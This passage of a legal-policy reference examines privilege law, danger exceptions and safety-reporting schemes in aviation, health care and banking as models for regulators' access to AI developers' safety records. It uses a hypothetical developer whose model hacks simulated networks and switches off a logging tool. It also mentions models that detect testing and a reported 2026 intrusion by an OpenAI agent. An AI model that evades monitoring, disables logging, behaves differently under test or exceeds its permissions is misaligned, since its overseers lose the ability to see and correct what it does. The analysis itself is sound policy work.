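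Smith warned the lawyer that Jones would probably attack again without treatment. Jones then pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and Smith learned that the sentencing judge would not be told about the danger. He went to court for permission to tell the authorities. The trial judge ordered him to tell them. An appeal court ruled that he could tell them but did not have to, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling by six votes to three.

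Jones had not asked anyone to help him commit a crime, so the crime-fraud exception did not apply. The Supreme Court of Canada set the privilege aside for public safety, after considering the clarity, seriousness and imminence of the danger. Clarity means a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, in this case prostitutes in one part of the city. Seriousness means a risk of death or serious bodily harm, which can include serious psychological harm, so a planned fraud would not be enough. Imminence means a sense of urgency, although the harm itself may not be expected soon.

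There was little evidence that the danger was imminent. Jones had broken his bail conditions by going back to the area, but he had attacked nobody during about a year of freedom. The majority reasoned that a man awaiting sentence would have been well aware of the consequences of his actions. In *Secrets and Lives*, the Canadian law professor Renke finds this reasoning disturbing because it treats Jones's restraint as cleverness. AI regulators could make the same mistake, since some models can tell when they are being tested. If regulators took good behaviour in a test as a sign of cunning, no test could show that a model was safe.

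The court let Smith disclose only the parts of his statement that showed an imminent risk of death or serious harm. The three dissenting judges would have let him give his opinion but not repeat Jones's confession, because dangerous people might otherwise avoid psychiatrists and go untreated. Renke replies that the dissenters offered no evidence for this prediction, and that an opinion without its grounds amounts to "trust me". His second point also applies to AI safety, since a regulator that could not see the underlying logs could do little with a researcher's conclusion that Marlow's monitoring is inadequate.

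### Permission to warn and power to compel

American lawyers have a similar permission. Rule 1.6(b)(1) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adapt, lets a lawyer reveal a client's information as far as the lawyer reasonably believes necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". This applies even if the client has done nothing wrong. The official comment, which appears in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules*, extends the permission to later harm if there is "a present and substantial threat" of it. One example is a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply.

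An older version of the rule required the harm to be imminent. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers competing obligations* gives the example of a company that has dumped plutonium. The plutonium will reach the groundwater and kill people, but not for years, so under the old rule the company's lawyer had to keep quiet.

Under the Model Rule, a lawyer "may" disclose, so a general counsel who stays silent does not violate it. A few states go further and require lawyers to disclose such dangers. Illinois does, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, as does the version of the rule published by the North Dakota Courts. The State Bar of California's rule is narrower and allows disclosure only to prevent a criminal act likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The state's Evidence Code has a similar exception to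 privilege itself. A hacker's attack using Marlow's model could qualify, but an accident caused by the model alone probably could not.

A rule that lets a lawyer warn of danger does not give the state a right to the lawyer's evidence. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Purcell v. District Attorney for Suffolk District* (1997) concerned Joseph Tyree, a maintenance man who had lost his job and was about to lose his apartment in the same building. He consulted Jeffrey Purcell, a legal aid lawyer, and threatened to burn the building down. Purcell told the police, who the next day found gasoline on a hallway floor, disconnected smoke detectors and bottles with wicks.

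Prosecutors charged Tyree with attempted arson and tried to make Purcell testify about the conversation. A trial judge ordered him to, but the state's highest court set the order aside. It held that Purcell's permission to warn the police "tells us nothing about the admissibility" of what he told them. The prosecutors could use the crime-fraud exception only if Tyree had wanted Purcell's help with the arson, and they had not shown that he did. The court also thought lawyers would hesitate to warn the police if prosecutors could use the warnings against the lawyers' clients.

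In *Purcell*, the police could act on the warning in time to stop a fire, but the prosecutors could not use the conversation to convict Tyree. A legislature could similarly separate prevention from punishment for AI by letting a regulator read a safety record to stop a dangerous launch while restricting the record's use in a later penalty case. Renke makes a similar suggestion that a lawyer might give prosecutors a privileged warning on condition that they use it only to protect potential victims.

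In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The case began in 1969, when a student told a psychologist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him briefly and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. A therapist can meet the duty to protect a victim by calling the police or the victim, without giving anyone the patient's file. If the therapist fails to meet it, the usual remedy is a lawsuit by the victim or the family after the harm.

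These rules depend on a professional who knows about the danger and is willing to disclose it. Marlow's general counsel works for the company and would rarely want to do so. A regulator would need a statute that let it apply to a judge on its own, using evidence from test summaries, incident reports or employees.

### Why English judges won't weigh privilege against danger

English law has no equivalent of *Smith v. Jones* for privileged papers. *Regina v. Derby Magistrates' Court, Ex parte B* (1996) arose from the murder of a girl in 1978. B confessed to the murder, then blamed his stepfather, and a jury acquitted him. Prosecutors charged the stepfather years later and called B as a witness. The House of Lords refused to let the stepfather's lawyers find out what B had first told his solicitors, although it might have helped to clear the stepfather.

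According to the summary *No Breach of Solicitor Client Confidence Allowed*, Lord Taylor recognised the public interest in courts having all the relevant material, but rejected weighing it against privilege on the facts of each case. He was concerned that if a judge could later decide that another interest mattered more, solicitors could not promise unconditional secrecy. Every client would then have to consider the risk of disclosure when deciding how much to tell a solicitor, including the great majority whose papers no judge would ever open.

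The Supreme Court of Canada accepts that drawback, and in *Smith v. Jones* it expressly disagreed with *Derby*. It also allows a separate exception where an innocent person might otherwise be convicted. *Lawyers can ask to suspend solicitor-client privilege rules to defend themselves* (Mach, 2026) reports that the court has since voted seven to two to let lawyers who face criminal charges ask for that exception too.

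Lord Taylor's argument is strong for a frightened client deciding what to confess, but weaker for a hacking score, which a developer needs for its own purposes whether or not an outsider may later see it. English judges weigh the public interest when a document is confidential but not privileged. In *W v Egdell* (1990), the Court of Appeal approved a psychiatrist's decision to send the authorities a report on a dangerous patient, although the patient's solicitors had commissioned it. Most of an AI developer's safety records are also confidential but not privileged, so *Derby* is an objection to a danger exception only for the few that are privileged.

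### Applying the criteria to an AI model

The requirement of identifiable victims fits AI models badly. Marlow's evaluation team knows that the model can break into a simulated power company's network, but not which real company a user might attack or who would lose power. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, and then did. California's supreme court rejected a duty to warn because he had not said which child. *Smith v. Jones* is more flexible. A threat to a whole city may be too vague, but judges can still lift the privilege if the harm is extremely serious and imminent.

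The requirement that victims be identifiable makes most sense when the remedy is to warn them. A regulator that can delay a launch doesn't need to know who the victims would be. Renke thinks the court gave this factor too much weight because it borrowed from lawsuits like *Tarasoff*, and points out that a city would not be too large a group if the client had biological weapons. In *Disclosing the Danger*, Flatt goes further and argues that many states' ethics rules could permit or even require lawyers to disclose clients' greenhouse gas emissions, whose victims are scattered around the world and mostly unidentifiable.

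The likelihood of a deadly attack is harder to judge. Marlow's model succeeded in 31 of 200 simulated attempts, or 15.5%. If each attempt were independent, a user who tried ten times would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. For a deadly attack, somebody would also have to try, get past Marlow's restrictions, and face a real network as weak as the simulated one, and the blackout would have to kill people. Suppose, without measurements to go on, that there is a 10% chance that a capable attacker tries, a 20% chance that the restrictions fail, and a 10% chance that a successful break-in causes deaths. Multiplying these by 81% gives about 0.16%, or one in 600. If the chance that somebody tries were 70%, the result would be 1.1%.

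How much time is left to prevent a harm matters more than how soon the harm will occur. An attack might come a year after Marlow's launch, so it isn't imminent in the ordinary sense. If Marlow runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model or tighten the restrictions during that year. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the last chance to prevent misuse is the day of release. The Illinois opinion lists the irreversibility of the consequences among the factors a lawyer should consider, and irreversibility is probably a better criterion than imminence for AI models.

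Experts will often disagree about the danger. The court in *Smith v. Jones* had only one psychiatrist's opinion, but at Marlow a second team might test the monitoring and find it adequate. Renke notes that even trained psychiatrists predict dangerousness no better than lay people do, and suggests requiring reasonable and probable grounds, as judged by a reasonable person. A judge could apply that standard to Marlow without deciding which team is right. The researcher has such grounds if the monitoring missed the 9 May incident. A regulator would need the test data to settle the disagreement, which is a reason to let it see the data, though not the lawyers' advice.

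### A 95% chance of one death and a 1% chance of 10,000

A test of reasonable certainty depends on how likely a death is but not on how many people might die. A warning that a model has a 95% chance of causing one death would therefore meet the test more easily than a warning that it has a 1% chance of causing 10,000.

| Warning | Chance of harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | "Reasonably certain"? |
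|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | No |

Warning B's expected death toll is about 105 times warning A's, but a lawyer could reveal only warning A under the Model Rule. The lawyer could argue that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is "a present and substantial threat", but the comment uses those words to explain what "reasonably certain" means, so they would be hard to apply to deaths that will almost certainly not happen.

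The result also depends on whether the deaths would come separately or together. If polluted water gives each of a town's 10,000 people an independent 1% chance of dying, the expected toll is again 100, and it is practically certain that somebody will die, so the lawyer may speak. If there is instead a 1% chance that a single explosion will kill everyone in the town, each person's risk and the expected toll are the same, but the lawyer must keep quiet. The rule works well for toxic waste but badly for the AI risks that most worry safety researchers, because one failure could hurt a great many people at once.

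A legislature could fix this by lowering the required probability as the severity rises. Renke thinks that even a low probability may justify extraordinary action if the harm is grave enough, and American judges have long weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss in negligence cases. The simplest version would open a record whenever the expected number of deaths reached 0.5. This would require a 50% probability for a threat to one person and 5% for a threat to ten.

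The obvious objection is that speculative catastrophes would justify compelling every developer to disclose every document about an advanced model. Suppose an employee believes that any such model has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected toll is eight deaths, well above the threshold. Nobody could refute the estimate, because no test can distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion.

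A minimum probability of, say, 1% would exclude such cases.

| Deaths if the harm happens | Required probability without a minimum | Required probability with a 1% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 16 billion | 1% |

Warning B would barely qualify under this rule. Many AI researchers put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI above 1%, but their estimates usually concern AI in general, so a minimum probability is not enough by itself. Renke requires a link between the danger and the particular client, and a danger exception for AI should likewise require evidence about a particular model, such as a test result or an incident. Marlow's hacking score would meet that requirement, but an employee's general pessimism about AI would not.

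The rule would still be imprecise. Marlow's risk falls below the minimum at 0.16% and qualifies at 1.1%, yet the two figures differ only in a guess about attackers. That much uncertainty is tolerable if the rule gives a regulator access only to test data, because reading the data unnecessarily does limited damage, but it is a poor basis for giving access to legal advice.

### What a danger exception would add

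To compare the two exceptions, suppose a new law shields all five of Marlow's documents, Marlow has hidden nothing, and a judge has found the danger serious enough. Under the limit in *Smith v. Jones*, the regulator would see only what it needs to prevent the harm.

| Document | Crime-fraud exception | Danger exception |
|---|---|---|
| Test result, 4 May | No | Yes |
| Incident report, 9 May | No | Yes |
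| Researcher's email, 12 May | No | Yes |
| Minutes, 18 May | No | Only passages that describe the risk or the chosen safeguards |
| General counsel's memo, 20 May | No | No, except for facts about the danger that are not available elsewhere |

The danger exception's biggest advantage is that it covers the researcher's email. The crime-fraud exception doesn't, even if Marlow has done wrong, because the researcher was trying to prevent the harm. The danger exception doesn't cover much of the minutes, since the regulator doesn't need to know which executive cared most about the launch date. It also doesn't cover an executive's request for help in disguising the incident if the request contains no information about the model, but the crime-fraud exception already covers that request.

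Without a new shield, a regulator can demand the first three documents, so a danger exception would matter mainly for privileged versions of the same information. The best example is the engineer's fuller account of the incident, which the general counsel requested on 10 May. If the danger was serious enough, the regulator could read the engineer's explanation of why the model switched off the logging tool, but not the general counsel's opinion on whether Marlow had to report the incident.

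## Candour, and how aviation, health care and banking protect safety reports

AI developers can argue, as the dissenting judges did in *Smith v. Jones*, that disclosure makes people less frank, because their staff may record fewer worries if a regulator can demand the records. Aviation, health care and banking all have rules that respond to this concern. The evidence that disclosure makes people less frank is weaker than supporters of the rules suggest, but the rules show how to protect frank reporting without hiding the facts.

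### How much silence would it take?

When an employee writes "the monitoring will miss this", a regulator could cite the sentence in a penalty case, a plaintiff could read it to a jury and a manager could resent it. If more outsiders can obtain such warnings, some employees will soften them, say them aloud instead or keep quiet. The company then has fewer written warnings to act on and may miss a danger it would otherwise have fixed. According to the candour argument, a power to compel safety records can therefore make products more dangerous even though regulators learn more.

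That follows only if people would stop recording many of their concerns. Marlow's staff recorded 40 concerns, four of them well founded. Suppose the executives act on half of the well-founded concerns, and a regulator who can read the file catches half of the ones they ignore. If the file is secret, Marlow fixes two of the four dangers. If the regulator can read it and staff still record everything, Marlow fixes three. If staff record less, the number fixed falls in proportion, so the power to compel does more good than harm as long as they still record over two-thirds of their concerns.

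These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that staff leave concerns unrecorded at random, although they may be most reluctant to write down the worst ones. Still, the calculation shows that a chilling effect has to be large to defeat the case for compulsion.

### Immunity for pilots

The oldest evidence comes from near misses between aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, believed that many went unreported because people feared punishment. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explains that from January 1968 the agency therefore took no action against anyone involved in a reported near miss, even if the report revealed a violation. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) announced that this immunity had ended on 31 December 1971.

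Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that reports then fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the programme. This gives the candour argument less support than it seems to, because Eisenbraun gives no counts and relies on testimony to Congress from heads of aviation associations who wanted to keep a later immunity. He also says the earlier immunity lasted about a year, but the FAA's own circulars show that it lasted four.

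After a 1974 airliner crash killed 92 people, the FAA tried again with a wider reporting programme, which attracted few reports. In 1976 it asked NASA to run the programme, and reports rose about tenfold, according to the same testimony. The FAA had already offered to waive discipline in 1975, so the rise is better evidence for changing who receives the reports than for immunity, to which supporters gave much of the credit. Pilots distrusted the FAA, partly because they thought it had manipulated data from the earlier near-miss study. NASA could not punish pilots, and their associations agreed to recommend the new system.

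In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, said that the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, about a quarter of the total, while the FAA had completed the other 324. Congressman John Burton replied that in more than a quarter of the blocked cases, the real problem was that the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed.

They compromised on a narrower immunity that covers only the person who files the report. People kept reporting, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes growth from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. More flights and better publicity may explain much of the increase, but people evidently did not need a broad immunity to keep reporting.

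Counts of reports can also mislead, because they can rise without pilots becoming any more candid. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, explains that the FAA nearly doubled its near-miss total for 1984, from 299 to 589, after finding that it had failed to log many reports.

### Denmark's patient-safety law

Denmark's Act on Patient Safety, in force since January 2004, is often cited as a law that made people speak up. Hospital staff must report adverse events, including near misses. Under the wording the Health Foundation quotes, someone who reports "shall not as a result of such reporting" face discipline from an employer, action by the health authority or criminal sanctions. A patient's complaint about the same event can still lead to discipline.

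*The Danish patient safety experience* (Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues, 2005) says staff reported 5,740 events in the first year, against the roughly 3,000 the authorities had expected. There was no comparison group or earlier national figure. The same law made reporting compulsory, so nobody can tell how much of the total came from the protection and how much from the duty. Reports were already rising in Copenhagen's public hospitals, which had run their own system since 2002. *Adverse events management* counts 6,011 there between 2002 and 2004. Lundgaard and colleagues wrote for the Danish Society for Patient Safety, which had campaigned for the law.

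Later figures make the link with legal protection look even weaker. The Copenhagen Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017) gives 51,039 hospital reports for 2013, about nine times the 2004 total, and 42,797 for 2016. Reports therefore fell by 16% in three years, although reporting was still free of sanctions. A patient-safety official told reporters that she could not say whether fewer incidents had occurred.

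The share of events that staff report is also unclear. An early evaluation summarised by the Health Foundation found that doctors reported 85% of the events they were involved in and nurses 89%. *Learning and feedback from the Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* (Moeller et al., 2016) cites an estimate of 4%. If the high figures came from asking staff, people may have forgotten the events they never reported.

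The early evaluation found that fear of sanctions stopped very few people from reporting. This could mean that the law worked, or that fear was never the main obstacle. Doubt that reports would prevent new incidents was a more common reason for not reporting, given by 16% of doctors and 20% of nurses. Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010), in *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*, found no evidence that the Act had made patients safer, and named the lack of follow-up as one of the biggest barriers to reporting. A researcher at Marlow whose last three warnings got no reply may stop writing them, even if the law protects her well.

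### A survey of 988 factories

Pilots and nurses report as individuals, but an AI developer also decides as a company how hard to look for problems. The closest evidence on companies comes from environmental law. *Privilege by Design* (Hester, 2022) counts 27 American states that have passed laws since 1993 to protect companies' audits of their own compliance. Some of these laws keep the audits from regulators and courts, and some waive fines for violations that the company finds and discloses.

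The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories to find out whether state environmental audit laws changed anything. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) reports the results.

| | States with a protective law | States with only an official policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
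| Factories that audited themselves | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |

Auditing rose by four percentage points in states with a law and by seven in states without one. The survey found no statistically significant effect of the laws on auditing. Ninety percent of factories said that finding and correcting violations before inspectors found them was a very important reason to audit.

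The survey has several weaknesses. Only 41% of the factories approached took part, and those that neglected audits may have been less willing to answer. Managers described their own conduct. State laws did not bind the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so the protection was incomplete. The EPA, which had long opposed these laws, employed Stoner and Miller and paid for the survey, though it did not write the questions. In states with a protective law, managers at 47% of the factories that did not audit still called the risk of regulators obtaining an audit a very important reason for not auditing.

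The survey also counted audits without measuring how frank they were. Without protection, a company might run as many tests but describe the results more vaguely, as the candour argument predicts. Still, the survey is better evidence than Denmark's first-year total because it compares places with and without protection. It suggests that companies audit themselves mainly for reasons other than protection.

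Hester, who has worked on disputes over audit privilege, concludes that both sides rely on assumptions with little empirical support, and proposes a field experiment. There are too few large AI developers to divide into meaningful groups for such an experiment, but it might compare teams within them.

### Judges who were not persuaded

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a candour argument in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). The university had refused tenure to Rosalie Tung, a professor at its business school, who complained of race and sex discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission demanded her file and those of five male colleagues. The university sought to withhold the confidential reviews, arguing that academics would stop being honest about each other if outsiders could read them.

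The Court unanimously refused to create a privilege, because Congress had not provided one and the reviews might be the only evidence of discrimination. It also doubted the prediction that disclosure would make reviews less candid. Some reviewers might hold back, but others would support their opinions with specific examples, and not all academics would hesitate to "stand up and be counted". In the same way, Marlow's researcher might write a better email if she expected a regulator to read it, giving test results instead of a general complaint. But she could lose her job more easily than many of those reviewers, who had tenure.

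American companies have also asked judges for a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would cover an organisation's frank review of its own failings even if no lawyer took part. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice case over a patient's death. A federal judge in Washington, D.C. refused to let the plaintiff see the minutes of staff meetings held to review the hospital's care, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other openly if a plaintiff could use their words in court.

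Few later judges have followed that case outside medicine. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee meetings held before his accident. The Ninth Circuit ordered the company to produce them. It reasoned that companies review safety anyway, to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow, and would rarely stop because an opponent might read the minutes. The court left open whether the privilege existed for other kinds of review. According to FindLaw, courts have rarely applied the privilege to environmental audits.

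*Dowling* fits Marlow's hacking test better than it fits a researcher's criticism of her managers, since she gains little by writing it down.

Legislatures have been more willing than judges to protect safety reports, especially those from hospitals. Butler Snow's *A Fifty State Survey of the Medical Peer Review Privilege* describes state laws that protect doctors' reviews of one another, although the laws differ widely and courts read them narrowly. The Federal Lawyer (2013) explains that some federal judges refused to create a federal privilege because Congress had left one out of its 1986 law on such reviews.

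### The dismissals at OpenAI

An employee may fear their employer as well as regulators and plaintiffs. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

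The researchers disagree. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

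OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak secrets, but even if OpenAI acted fairly, colleagues who don't know which disclosures it forbids may say less to outside investigators. A rule that kept their emails from regulators would not reassure them, because their employer can already read the emails. Alabama's request for the names of worried OpenAI staff could also discourage people from speaking, but only the company can dismiss them.

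### NASA's reporting system

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA still runs, protects the person who reports. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can send NASA a report. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident, and an analyst may call the pilot for details. NASA then removes the names and looks for patterns across reports. In the system's early years, NASA aimed to remove the names within 72 hours. The FAA may not ask NASA for anything that would reveal who was involved, and NASA may not supply it.

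A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. The programme excludes crimes and accidents. According to Eisenbraun, reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, in both cases with the reporter's name still attached.

The FAA can still investigate an incident through radar data or other witnesses. If it finds a violation, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days. NASA (2016) lists further conditions, including no earlier violation in the past five years. The act must also have been inadvertent, so the waiver does not cover a pilot who broke a rule on purpose.

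NASA can warn of a danger without naming the person who reported it. Eisenbraun describes a pilot who was approaching Las Vegas at night when a controller assigned him an altitude of 3,500 feet. The minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His report was the second about the same problem. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure without needing to know who either pilot was.

### Patient safety in America and England

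The American Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects a hospital's analysis of its own mistakes. Hospitals can voluntarily send reports and analyses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them and gives advice. Material that a hospital prepares for the organisation and sends to it is privileged, and so are deliberations within the hospital's internal reporting system. Patients who sue, licensing boards and most government agencies cannot obtain either.

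The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, or information that the hospital collects or keeps separately. In 2017 Florida's supreme court held that the privilege also does not cover incident reports that state law requires. By the same logic, if SB 53 requires a report, a developer could not protect it by also sending it to a protected body.

The Act's crime exception resembles the crime-fraud exception, but it does not require that the protected material helped anyone commit the crime, so a warning can qualify. A judge can release the material for a criminal case after reading it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Other exceptions allow certain voluntary disclosures, such as to the Food and Drug Administration about a product it regulates, but no general exception lets a regulator demand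 the material because patients are in danger.

The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing an employee who reports in good faith, either directly to the outside body or to the hospital so that it can pass the report on. Marlow's researcher would probably value that protection more than any limit on what a regulator can read.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has stronger powers. It investigates risks to patients to prevent more harm, without deciding who is to blame, and can require people to answer questions and hand over documents. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, it may not disclose the unpublished material it holds for an investigation, except in listed circumstances. This ban applies to requests from patients' lawyers, employers, professional regulators and the police.

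Under one exception in the Act, the chief investigator can disclose material to someone able to act on it if this is necessary to address a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public. Another exception covers offences against the investigation, such as giving it false information. For anything else, an outsider must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations and to patient safety. The court must therefore consider the candour argument, but it can still order disclosure.

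England's investigators do not answer to the officials who discipline hospitals. *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* describes a similar arrangement in Norway, where one authority supervises health services and another investigates serious incidents. England's arrangement may change, because a government-commissioned review recommended in 2025 that the investigators move into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can penalise them. Staff might then trust the investigators less, even if the rules on disclosure stayed the same.

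### Banks and selective waiver

Banks can avoid the waiver rule that discourages AI developers from showing privileged test reports to regulators. Some companies have argued for selective waiver, under which a client can show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from others. One federal appeals court accepted this argument in 1978, but most have rejected it. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even though the owner of the documents had a confidentiality agreement with prosecutors.

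Congress made an exception for banks in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), giving privileged information to a banking supervisor does not waive the privilege against anyone else. If a bank gives its supervisor legal advice on a risky loan programme, it can still withhold that advice from a customer who sues.

The statute gives a bank little protection from the supervisor, which can use what it reads in an enforcement action. The statute needs no exception for danger, because the supervisor already has the document and can act on it. The ordinary crime-fraud exception still applies if a customer or prosecutor claims that the bank used its lawyers to commit a fraud. The statute does not require a bank to hand over privileged papers, and banks and supervisors have disagreed about whether a bank must do so.

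Private plaintiffs lose little from selective waiver, though it can seem unfair that the government sees evidence they cannot. Without the statute, a cautious bank might have shown the document to nobody. Sharing it gives the supervisor a chance to correct the problem before more customers need to sue.

| Scheme | What is shielded | From whom | Exception for crime | Exception for danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
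| NASA's reporting system | Reports and the identities of those involved | The FAA, in enforcement actions | Crimes are excluded, and reports of them go to the Justice Department | NASA can issue warnings without names |
| Patient Safety Act, United States | Reports and analyses made for a patient safety organisation | Courts, litigants and most agencies | A judge can release evidence of a crime after a private reading | No general exception |
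| Health Services Safety Investigations Body, England | Unpublished material that it holds for an investigation | Almost everyone outside it | Offences against the investigation; otherwise the High Court decides | Serious and continuing risks to safety |
| 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) | Privileged material that a bank gives a supervisor | Everyone except that supervisor | The ordinary crime-fraud exception | None needed for the supervisor |

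### Why the facts stay available

None of these schemes lets an organisation hide a fact by putting it in a protected report. A patient who sues can still get the medical chart, the FAA can still use radar data, and a bank's customer can still ask for the loan records. English investigators must keep their copies of a hospital's documents secret, but the originals are no more secret than before.

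The candour argument is much weaker for facts. A hospital needs accurate charts to treat its patients, just as Marlow needs its test scores, and would not stop keeping them because an outsider might read them. But a nurse who was tired and misread a label can easily leave that out of her report. Other people also have a stronger claim to the facts. An injured patient needs to know which drug the hospital gave, but can often prove a case without the discussion of how to prevent the next mistake.

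If the shield covered facts too, a company could send its most damaging records to a protected body and then tell everyone else they were confidential. The American and English schemes prevent this by protecting a particular channel, not everything anyone writes about safety. If Marlow's engineer wrote to such a body explaining frankly how the team had given the model too many permissions, that account could be protected. The original incident report of 9 May would stay available, and so would the researcher's email, because she sent it to her manager in the ordinary course of work.

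The division is less clear in practice. Her prediction that the monitoring would miss similar behaviour is a judgement, but a regulator may need it to know what to test. The schemes deal with this by letting someone outside the organisation read the judgement and warn others of the danger, as NASA did with the altitude at Las Vegas.

### What AI developers lack

AI developers have no equivalent of NASA or the English investigators. METR comes closest, but it is a private nonprofit that needs a company's cooperation to gain access. It has no statutory power to question employees and cannot offer legal protection for what they say. An investigator's promise of confidentiality gives employees little protection if contact with an invited investigator can lead to dismissal, as Korbak says happened to him.

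AI developers also lack many comparable incidents. NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year by the late 1970s, and Danish health services produced about 195,000 in 2018, according to Graversen (2019). Suppose five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, close to the total that California alleges for OpenAI, and one fault caused 1% of them. A central body would receive four examples, whereas the same rate would produce 50 among 5,000 aviation reports. The four might also come from different models, including one that its developer had already withdrawn.

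Reports are also harder to anonymise when they could have come from only a few people or companies. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft into Las Vegas, so removing a name usually hides the person. A competitor might recognise Marlow from a report of the 9 May incident, and Marlow would almost certainly recognise the engineer. Removing enough detail to protect the engineer could leave too little for anyone else to learn from.

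The FAA can suspend pilots' licences, so an offer not to do so gives them a reason to report safety problems. AI engineers do not need a licence, so a regulator's promise not to punish them has little value. A promise not to penalise the company would matter more to its executives, but it would not stop them from punishing an engineer who reported a problem.

Bank supervisors have a different advantage. They examine banks routinely, and a bank expects to deal with the same agency for years. Selective waiver makes it easier for the bank to share privileged documents with that agency. No American agency examines AI developers in this way, so even with selective waiver, a developer might see no reason to share its lawyers' memo.

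## A disclosure rule for AI developers, tested on cases from 2026

A legislature considering whether regulators should see more of what AI developers know about their models has at least four options. It could keep present law, extend the crime-fraud exception to serious safety misconduct, add a danger exception, or grade access by what a document contains. The graded rule is original to this reference, though parts of it come from the schemes for pilots, hospitals and banks.

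Three events from 2026 show where the rules differ. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to launch, and a news report described employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubt their companies can safely release their strongest models. No court has found wrongdoing in any of them.

### Four candidate rules

Under current law, an agency can demand unprivileged safety records that are relevant to an inquiry within its authority. It can read privileged records only if they furthered a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, another serious wrong.

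The second rule would add serious safety misconduct to those wrongs. A workable definition is a developer's knowing breach of a legal safety duty that creates a risk of grave harm, even if the breach is neither a crime nor a fraud. If Marlow's executives knew that cutting the promised two-week trial to three days violated SB 53 and would probably let dangerous behaviour through, legal advice that helped them do it would lose its protection. Australia's Evidence Act 1995 already has a similar rule for evidence in court, which removes privilege from communications that further an act carrying a civil penalty.

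The danger exception would open privileged papers when a judge finds that a particular model poses a serious enough threat, with at least a 1% chance of the harm. Neither this rule nor the second would change an agency's access to unprivileged papers.

The graded rule sorts documents into three classes. The first class is factual records, such as test results, logs and incident reports, which are available on demand even if a lawyer ordered the test. The statute would have to expressly override privilege for these records. It would also require the developer to write a factual account of every reportable incident, so that the only good explanation could not be in a lawyer's file.

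The safety regulator can obtain deliberations only when a stated trigger is met. It can use them to prevent harm, for instance by delaying a launch, but cannot use them to penalise anyone except for deliberate deception. Legal advice stays under the ordinary crime-fraud exception.

The limits on deliberations bind only the safety regulator. Other agencies and private opponents keep whatever powers they have to demand the originals from the developer, so Alabama could still send its subpoena. This makes the rule less reassuring for staff, but it prevents a company from hiding an email from everyone else by giving the safety regulator a copy.

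| Rule | Trigger | Link to the document | Proof | Who decides | Who receives it | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law: unprivileged papers | A lawful inquiry | Relevance | No proof of wrongdoing | The agency; a court if the company refuses | The agency | Anything within its authority, including penalties |
| Present law: privileged papers | Crime or fraud; other serious wrongs in some courts | It furthered the wrong | From probable cause to more likely than not | A judge | The party that asked | The investigation or lawsuit |
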